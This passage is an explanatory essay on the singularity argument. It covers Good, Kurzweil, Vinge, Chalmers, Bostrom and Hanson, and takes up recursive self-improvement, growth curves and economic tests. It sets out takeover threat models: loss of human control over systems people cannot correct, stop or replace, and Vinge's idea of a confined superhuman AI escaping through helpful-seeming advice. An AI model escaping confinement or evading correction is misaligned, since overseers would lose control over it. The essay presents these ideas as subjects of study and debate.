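# The singularity argument, and the case that self-improving AI is too narrow a goal

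## The argument and its main terms

The singularity argument is the claim that machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine ability, and that human affairs would then change faster than anyone could foresee. Versions of it have circulated since the middle of the twentieth century. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Later writers most often quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing.

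Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good claimed in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not mean the argument mainly as a warning. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

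Good's reasoning is close to a deduction as far as "could design better machines", but it needs a further premise to reach an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of some input that better machines cannot supply. As a made-up example, suppose the first machine designs a successor that does the same work for 20% less, the next design saves a further 10%, and the percentage saving keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but the cost never falls below about 65% of its starting level.

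### The five steps

Good's idea now worries people in the AI industry. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported a warning from AI pioneers and executives that the world is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion.

1. AI can take over AI research, meaning the science and engineering that make AI systems more capable: experiments, code, data and training methods.
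2. Each improvement helps the next enough for progress to accelerate without people.
3. The resulting systems could do all human work. The end point is full automation, in which machines can do every task that production needs, at least as well and as cheaply as people.
4. People could not keep control of these systems. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems on which outcomes depend.
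5. AI development leads there by default, that is, if nobody makes a special effort to bring about something else.

Good combined several of these steps. His definition assumes much of step 3, because his machine already surpasses people at every intellectual task before the explosion starts. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the reasoning as explicit premises. The current argument usually starts from a more modest system, one that is good at AI research, so it needs a separate account of how skill at improving AI would carry over to nursing, plumbing or running a court.

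The early steps are also easy to confuse. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish the claims that AI can assist research, that better AI strengthens this assistance, and that research could become autonomous enough to sustain the improvement. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish either of the others. They also point out that people can have inadequate control over a system even without any acceleration. Someone who rejects step 2 therefore still has to address step 4.

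A further claim, about value, is that building ever stronger goal-achieving machines serves a narrow-boundary goal, one that counts effects on few beings, by few measures, over a short time, and ignores the rest. This claim would stand even if everything went to plan. Its proponents are Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes and speaks on civilisational risk and co-founded the Consilience Project, and Nate Hagens, who works on energy and ecological limits. They have developed the idea in conversation on Hagens's podcast, *The Great Simplification*. Someone could accept the claim while thinking an intelligence explosion impossible, or reject it because they expect an explosion and welcome it.

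### What "improving AI" means

Today's chatbots run on neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, usually the most expensive stage of training, software runs enormous amounts of text through the network. At each point the network predicts the next fragment of text, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months.

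The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on narrower material. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the technique behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to right answers. Engineers also wrap the finished model in a harness, ordinary software that gives it tools, files and the means to work through a task in many steps. The industry calls a model in such a harness an agent.

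Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone which change to this process will help, so they try ideas on small models, compare the results, and use the ones that work in the next expensive training run. Computing power goes into training, experiments and running finished models, some of which now do research work. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories often devote a large part of their computing power to experiments, so a laboratory with many ideas but few chips may still progress slowly.

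The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), lists six ways AI could improve AI: it could develop better ways of making chips, design better chips for existing factories, make pretraining quicker, make pretraining yield a more capable model, fine-tune its own weights, or modify its own harness. Ord estimates that one cycle of improvement takes decades for a successor to the lithography machines that print today's chips, months for better pretraining, and seconds for a redesigned harness. He expects the fastest cycles to soon stop producing gains if the rest of the system stays as it is, because each changes only a small part of what makes a model capable.

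A better training method can produce a more capable model, or the same ability with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the second kind of gain algorithmic efficiency. They write that, by one simple measure, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a little over 2.5 times a year. Efficiency matters to the argument because it would let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. Ord says this kind of growth would strictly be a "labour explosion", because it would add many more researchers without necessarily making them cleverer.

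### Mechanism, process and end state

People often use the terms "recursive self-improvement", "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" interchangeably. Noah Smith, introducing Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) on his blog, describes a widespread belief in AI circles that self-improvement will bring a "fast takeoff" and with it a Singularity. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a mechanism, an intelligence explosion as a process that the mechanism might drive, and a singularity as the state in which the process might end.

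**Recursive self-improvement** means that AI systems improve AI, so that each gain helps produce the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself, whatever its parts are. The process need not be a program that rewrites its own code, which is what the word leads many readers to picture. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, goes further and treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, which may include human researchers, laboratories, computers, evaluation procedures and the organisations that put new models to use, alongside the AI.

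Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. Ord applies it to everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and he includes loops that soon fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues cite a much stricter recent usage, which reserves the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. They also warn that the loosest usage, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, would cover almost any technology in history. For a sceptic, the wide usage hides the main issue, which is the difference between improving components under human direction and a self-sustaining process. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) calls the first "a radically different achievement" from the second. Much of this disagreement is about how to use a word, and the two sides could agree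 on every fact about what AI systems do today.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a more useful test. A system passes one round if the successor it helps to build can make the next advance more easily, either by achieving a similar step with less effort or a bigger step with the same resources. The process counts as recursive self-improvement only if the gain recurs from one generation to the next. The test leaves open how many people remain involved in building each system.

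The same question arises in step 2, where "without people" could mean either that no human takes part or that progress accelerates without *more* people. The second reading is closer to what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress even if the supply of human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stops growing. A laboratory could meet that condition while keeping its full staff. This weaker condition is the one that economic models can test, and meeting it is enough to start an explosion.

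An **intelligence explosion** is a rapid, self-amplifying rise in AI ability, in which each generation of AI builds a more able one. Burtsev shows that progress can be fast without amplifying itself, for instance when a company buys more chips and hires more researchers, while a self-amplifying process can begin too slowly for anyone to tell it from ordinary progress. The speed of progress is therefore weak evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use the term much more narrowly, for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

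Mathematicians use "singularity" in that narrow sense, for a point at which a curve goes straight up. Ord uses the word this way, but is not sure whether anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity. The usual view is that the model stops matching reality first. In the wider debate, a **singularity** is a break in history caused by machine intelligence, after which change is too fast or too strange to forecast. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), considered superhuman intelligence essential to it, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. The inventor Ray Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045. Current use can be looser still. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind,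 as speaking of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", a claim that would be hard to disprove by observation.

### Three cases

Some companies that build AI use coding assistants, which are AIs that write software at an engineer's request. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see such tools as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see a change as mundane as the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. By Ord's wide definition, a coding assistant at such a company already takes part in recursive self-improvement. By the test in *From Grind to Grasp*, we would first have to know whether it helped to make a successor that gets the next improvement with less work. Programmers have long used compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, to build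 better compilers, and no explosion followed. Saving engineers time on coding also does not always shorten the whole cycle, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, an experiment may still depend on scarce computing power. The assistant is therefore partial evidence for step 1 but very little evidence for step 2.

An AI that tunes its successor's training comes closer to what Good had in mind. Such a system might choose the mix of training data and the size of each adjustment to the weights, run trials, and pass the best settings to the next model. For the loop to continue, the next model must be better at tuning, not just at a task such as translating Portuguese. Zhang and colleagues follow the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in calling improvement within a fixed method "weak" self-improvement, which they expect to run into diminishing returns. "Strong" self-improvement also improves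 the ability to improve, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached it. Most of the autonomous loops they review level off quickly, and even the most sophisticated still depend on benchmarks and evaluation criteria from outside the loop. Even strong self-improvement would not guarantee an explosion, because each better tuner might find less left to tune.

The last case is a laboratory run by AI agents, which propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments, judge the results and train the next model. Nobody has shown such a laboratory working from end to end, but serious people are planning for it. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims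 to speed up and eventually automate machine-learning research, Axios reported in August 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* instead predicts that, for the foreseeable future, humans will still make the improvements that need new ideas or fundamental changes of design.

Such a laboratory would complete step 1 and satisfy even the strictest definition of recursive self-improvement. It could still fail at step 2, because its agents would need chips, time for experiments and ideas worth finding. The departure of the last human researcher would not mark the start of an explosion either. Burtsev uses the term "operational closure" for the share of AI's potential contribution that survives checking, integration and training to reach the successor. It can be high where people check and integrate results efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous workflow whose results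 keep failing evaluation. A laboratory of people and agents could therefore enter self-amplifying growth while an agents-only rival that rapidly produced faulty results did not.

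## Kurzweil's singularity and the argument from accelerating technology

Good's argument begins with a single machine that can design a better one. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked for decades on speech and character recognition, argues from history instead. He holds that technological progress has always been accelerating, and that machines with human abilities are the next step in that trend. His argument doesn't require AI to take over AI research at the start, because people, tools and money can drive the acceleration until machines can contribute.

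### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people use the tools of one period to make the tools of the next, so each round of invention takes less time. His example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) is that engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now design new ones on workstations that work out many of the details. A technology that improves also attracts more money, which speeds it up again. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A steady doubling would give closer to 15,000, but he assumes that the doubling itself speeds up.

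Kurzweil accepts that progress in any single technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and then levelling off, after which a different technology takes over. He counts five such technologies in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. The general trend is not in much doubt. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012.

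Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On that estimate, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain by about 2023, and of all human brains by about 2049. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his two best-known forecasts: that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

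This ending differs from the one in the five steps. Kurzweil writes that progress "will literally get out of our control", but he expects people to take part in it by connecting their brains to machines and becoming far more intelligent. In the escape story, people remain outside the systems that take over. Kurzweil thinks the resulting civilisation would still be human, since its machines would derive from human designs, and that superhuman intelligences would serve people who stayed unenhanced. But the machines' human origins don't settle what they would pursue, so he needs an argument for the merger beyond the growth curves.

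### Vinge and the three schools

Vinge had also relied on the trend in hardware. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes to it: AI, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. He compared the change to the arrival of humans, who can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster than other animals can adapt through natural selection. He argued that still faster minds would make our present models of the world useless, and reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

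Vinge still made some predictions about the singularity. He thought that competition would defeat any ban, because a country that held back would only let someone else build the technology first. He also thought that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers has years of thinking time to devise helpful advice that would also set the prisoner free. These predictions are consistent with his view that people can't foresee life after the singularity in detail, just as an amateur who plays a chess grandmaster can predict the result but not the moves. Kurzweil goes further than Vinge and holds that people can reason abstractly enough to describe that life in some detail.

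Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished these views in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He put Kurzweil in the school of accelerating change, whose strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. He put Vinge in the event horizon school, whose strong claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. He placed himself with Good in the intelligence explosion school. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, though the growth need not follow a smooth curve.

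Yudkowsky argues that the modest versions of these claims support one another, while the strong versions conflict. Kurzweil's own dates show the conflict. He expected one cent to buy the computing power of all human brains by about 2059, thirty years after he expected machines to match people. If those machines could speed up research as Good imagined, computing should become that cheap much earlier, and if Vinge is right, nobody can predict the date at all. An advocate therefore can't use the smooth curve both to date the singularity and to predict what happens after it.

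### Curves that reach infinity

Exponential growth has a constant percentage growth rate. A quantity that doubles every two years, for example, is about a million times as large after forty years, but it remains finite however long we wait. A quantity that grows hyperbolically reaches infinity at a definite date, because its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

The speed explosion is a thought experiment that produces such a curve. Suppose AI researchers need two years to make computers twice as fast. Once they run on the new computers they think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and the total is

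2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After ten doublings the researchers run 1,024 times as fast, and just under four years have passed. The eleventh doubling takes about 17 hours. Their speed after *t* years follows the curve 4/(4 − *t*), which equals 2 at year two and 4 at year three, and has no finite value at year four.

The result depends on two assumptions: each doubling takes the same amount of thought, and nothing except thinking takes time. If building and testing the new computers adds three months to every round, no doubling can take less than three months. The total time then has no limit, and growth settles into an exponential of nearly sixteenfold a year, which is very fast but never reaches infinity. If instead every doubling needs twice as much thought as the one before, the extra speed only offsets the extra thought, and every doubling takes two years. Growth models of AI try to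 capture how fast research gets harder.

Doubling times can keep shrinking without growth becoming infinite in a finite time. If successive doublings took two years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the total time would grow without limit. Kurzweil's curve is of this kind. He assumes that knowledge of how to build computers (*W*) grows at a rate proportional to computing power, and that computing power is proportional to knowledge. This gives d*W*/d*t* = *cW*, an ordinary exponential. He then assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which produces a double exponential, where the growth rate itself rises exponentially. If he had made computing power proportional to the square of knowledge, the equation would have been d*W*/d*t* = *cW*², which gives hyperbolic growth.

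Kurzweil says that growth rates "remain finite" and that the break in history is only how the change looks to unenhanced people. This partly answers the historian Michael Bess, who objects in *Appendix L* that the reasoning becomes absurd if progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on. If the doubling time kept halving, all the doublings would fit within 28 years, but Kurzweil's equations don't require the halving to continue.

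### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, also relies on a chart of great events, from the beginnings of the universe to the internet, that occur at ever shorter intervals. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled data that Kurzweil used for the chart, and describes their weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He gathered 302 events from lists by various authors and grouped them into 28 milestones. He had supplied the dates for one list himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the material came from a biology professor's class assignment. He also assumed that all milestones are equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap counts as more change by definition. Modis concedes that people's better memory for recent events could explain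 the whole pattern.

Modis fitted a curve on which change grows exponentially from each milestone to the next. It predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change soon after 2022. An S-curve put the next milestone in 2033. About twenty years after his first forecasts, Modis judged in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones on the accelerating schedule had appeared. This is weaker evidence against Kurzweil than it appears, because the gaps on that schedule shrink by about half each time. In calendar years, the schedule therefore follows the hyperbola of the speed explosion, not the milder curve of Kurzweil's 2001 essay. Someone also has to decide what counts as a milestone, and an admirer of Kurzweil could nominate deep learning or gene editing.

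Modis's broader objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. An S-curve is almost identical to an exponential curve at first, and he calculates that the two differ clearly only once growth has reached about 13% of its ceiling. He concludes from US oil production, transistor counts and world population that a trend which has begun to transform society has at most a fourteenfold increase left.

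Kurzweil replies that new technologies take over as old ones level off. Modis answers that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Modis is probably right about the distant future, and Kurzweil also expects physical limits to matter within a couple of centuries. They disagree about where the ceiling lies, and Modis's own record suggests how hard that is to estimate early. He expected internet use outside the United States and Europe to level off at 33% of the population within about ten years, but by the early 2020s well over half of people there were online.

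### From computing power to ability

Kurzweil treats hardware as powerful as the brain as necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI. He has a good answer to people who think his estimate of the brain's computing power is too low. Nordhaus's estimate is fifty times as high, but if computing power doubles every year, hardware that meets it would arrive less than six years later.

More computing power does not supply the software, however, so Kurzweil's date for when computers would match the brain's computing power was not a prediction of when they would match its abilities. In 2001 he thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain's design, eventually with the help of scanning robots the size of blood cells, which he expected by about 2030. Today's leading models came from training on text instead. He had mentioned training neural networks to read as another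 possibility, and the cheap computing he predicted helped make it practical, so the hardware trend still mattered a great deal.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asked what an approaching singularity would look like in economic statistics. Better computers need not speed up the whole economy, because people also need food and other goods that aren't information, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace these other goods and inputs. If it replaces them easily, spending and investment move towards the fastest-improving part of the economy and total growth accelerates. If not, the slower-improving parts limit total growth, and faster computers eventually make little difference.

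He used US data, mostly ending between 2012 and 2014, for seven tests.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | A slight shift away from them | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3% a year on average since 1949, drifting down | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
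| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, ever faster | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

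Nordhaus defined the singularity as the point where economic growth passes 20% a year. He projected the two positive trends forward and put that point about a century or more away. He also considered the complaint that official statistics miss the value of free online services, and estimated that counting this value would add only about 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

These results count against Kurzweil's claim that progress in general was already accelerating, since a rate of progress that doubles every decade should show up somewhere in productivity. They are much weaker evidence against a future intelligence explosion. In Nordhaus's simulation, with computers improving by 10% a year and information replacing labour fairly easily, growth takes about 70 years to become extremely fast, so we should expect the economy to look ordinary early on. The economist Robin Hanson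 points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model although the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus therefore left out the loop that Good described, and his data predate the AI systems of the 2020s.

### Kurzweil's record and the 2029 forecast

Kurzweil has made many forecasts specific enough to check. In *Accelerating Intelligence* he wrote that by 2009 computers would disappear from view, glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, and fast wireless connections would be everywhere. The wireless forecast came closest, but people in 2009 were still looking at ordinary screens. His 2001 forecast that computers would read and model what they had read by the second decade of the century has held up much better, though how well depends on what counts as understanding a text. *Halfway to the Singularity* credits him with predicting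 the direction of technical change, but finds him no better than others at judging how society will take up an invention. It also finds that he becomes less accurate the further ahead he looks, which would make his forecast for 2029 safer than the one for 2045.

As of October 2026, the 2029 forecast has a little over three years left, and no machine yet meets it. In 2001 Kurzweil set a demanding standard for human-level ability, which included music, creativity, physical movement and responding properly to emotion. Fully automated AI research, which Clark thinks likely by the end of 2028, is a much narrower achievement, and a system could reach it without being able to do physical work such as repairing a boiler. If such a system then brought the remaining abilities within a year, Kurzweil's date would be right, but the cause would be the kind of explosion that Good described, which Kurzweil's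 smooth curves of 2001 did not include.

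## The argument that machines will design better machines

Kurzweil's curves lead up to machines that match people, but they don't tell us what happens once those machines do the research. David Chalmers returned to Good's answer in 2010 and rewrote it as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

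1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He adds "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He doesn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because otherwise the argument would amount to little more than the claim that AI++ will come unless something stops it. For example, if AI+ systems did their best to build better successors but lacked the ability, that would not be a defeater, and premise 3 would be false.

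### From AI to AI+

Chalmers has two arguments for premise 1. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan should manage it much faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a response to 26 articles about his paper, Chalmers wrote that the argument from evolution should take a secondary role. One reason was an objection from Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that even if intelligence evolved on very few planets, we would still find ourselves on one of them.

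These arguments make it hard to deny step 1, that a machine could someday take over AI research, but they give little indication of when. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

Premise 2 depends on there being what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a method of making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved to make more intelligent ones. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but people can't produce more intelligent children simply by improving how they reproduce. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, because even a perfect simulation is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so premise 2 seems more plausible now than it did in 2010,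 when Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Chalmers's levels don't match step 1 exactly. An average person can't do AI research, so a machine could count as AI and be useless in a laboratory, while a brilliant machine researcher might fail at things most people find easy. Chalmers handles this by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs an ability that amplifies itself, as programming might if better programmers can create still better ones. Improving that ability must also improve others. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would improve in this way than the ability to be happy, and he regards the strength of these links as an open question.

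### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings at least an equal gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and the forty-ninth machine in the line is over 100 times as intelligent as the people who started it. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5% and then 2.5%, no machine in the line is more than about 21% more intelligent than those people. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for perhaps a hundred generations of one type of machine.

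His evidence for it is thin. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) finds two faults in this example. First, it comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis purely in terms of design ability, but the example would no longer support it, because Turing's machines had no design ability.

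The AI researcher Drew McDermott had earlier attacked the same premise. By Chalmers's account, he argued that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit, and that no method is extendible forever. Chalmers answers that in his argument a machine is next in line only if it improves on its predecessor by at least a fixed amount, so shrinking steps don't qualify. He adds that he uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough, and expects more intelligent systems to find new methods after that. These replies show that McDermott misread the argument's structure, but not that the next machine in line will exist. Chalmers accepts that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was disappointed that none of the commentators had examined it.

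A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks tested Good's argument with a parody. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this, though the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that being 10% better at teaching may not make one's pupils 10% better at it, and that the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. Machines don't share the brain's limit, but proponents of Good's argument still have to show that a better AI designer produces proportionately better designers.

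### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* replaces the single thesis with two quantities that can vary separately. As Thorstad sets it out,

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Bostrom supposes that a system that does its own design work supplies optimization power in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. How its intelligence grows then depends on recalcitrance.

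| Recalcitrance as *I* rises | Rate of improvement | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to *I* | Constant | Linear |
| Stays the same | Proportional to *I* | Exponential |
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | Proportional to *I*² | Hyperbolic |

Exponential growth may be too slow to produce a singularity. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, long enough for people to notice and respond. To get faster growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls as 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence. In his model, intelligence approaches infinity as time approaches 18 months.

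Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because engineers could quickly improve the first brain simulation, give a system a larger library, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds it plausible that these steps would bring short bursts of progress, and Bostrom accepts that improvements to brain simulations may soon bring diminishing returns. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be all that is missing, or that a system might cross a threshold in general reasoning and then start improving itself. Thorstad replies that in suggesting these two possibilities, Bostrom restates the hope of an intelligence explosion without giving evidence for it.

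Bostrom also argues from history that if computers doubled in capability every 18 months while the effort behind them stayed constant, each additional unit of capability must have taken less effort than the last. Thorstad objects that the effort didn't stay constant, since maintaining the pace of chip improvement took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But this weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Doubling every two years over that period multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so the research needed for each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If machines supplied design effort in proportion to their transistor counts, Bostrom's equation would still give runaway growth.

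Thorstad's other objection is stronger. The number of transistors on a circuit grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Unless we know how intelligence depends on hardware, we can infer little about recalcitrance from the history of chips.

### One system or a whole economy

Bostrom expected a fast intelligence explosion to leave a single project far ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about this online in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) contains their posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

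Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thinks information also leaks between competitors who share standards and buy from one another, which limits how far any of them can pull ahead.

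Yudkowsky agreed that the factors on Hanson's list matter, and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its later work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant by recursivity, and saw no reason why AI systems should build on their own successes more than human teams do.

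The leader's advantage depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose every laboratory can copy the leader's work after six months. If AI ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. So even if Hanson is right about ordinary technology, a sufficiently fast explosion would favour one system. But leaks matter until a system is growing very fast, and during the slower stages it needs the same small insights as everybody else.

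Hanson's objection applies to a secretive AI-run laboratory as much as to a single program, but it doesn't rule out rapid growth. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) reports Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thought superhuman machines might cut the doubling time to months or even weeks, with the gains spread among many competitors.

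### Faster minds and better minds

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter broadly accepts Chalmers's argument but asks what would explode. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the programs and their world equally, the only change they might notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra power is used to run more programs instead, no individual becomes more intelligent, though the society as a whole might. People watching from outside would see activity too fast to follow and eventually something close to random noise. Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the programs keep improving their algorithms.

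If only the programs speed up, and not their surroundings, each program has more time to think between observations. Its decisions are then better reasoned, but it has less new information for each one. Sped-up AI researchers would be in a similar position if their experiments still took weeks. Hutter suspects that extra thought can extract only so much from limited information. Chalmers agrees with Hutter that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. In his answer to McDermott, he argues that speed and numbers alone could have enormous effects, since a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be far beyond us. For step 2, the more practical question is how much of the work is thinking.

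Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, which no player can improve on. Chess has one too, although no computer we could build could find it by searching every possible game. Hutter helped to define a general measure of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It scores every agent between 0 and 1, and no computer can run the best possible agent. A maximum would make infinite intelligence impossible, but it matters for the next few decades only if people are already near it. Hutter doubts that we are, but says he can't rule it out.

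### Objections to a machine working alone

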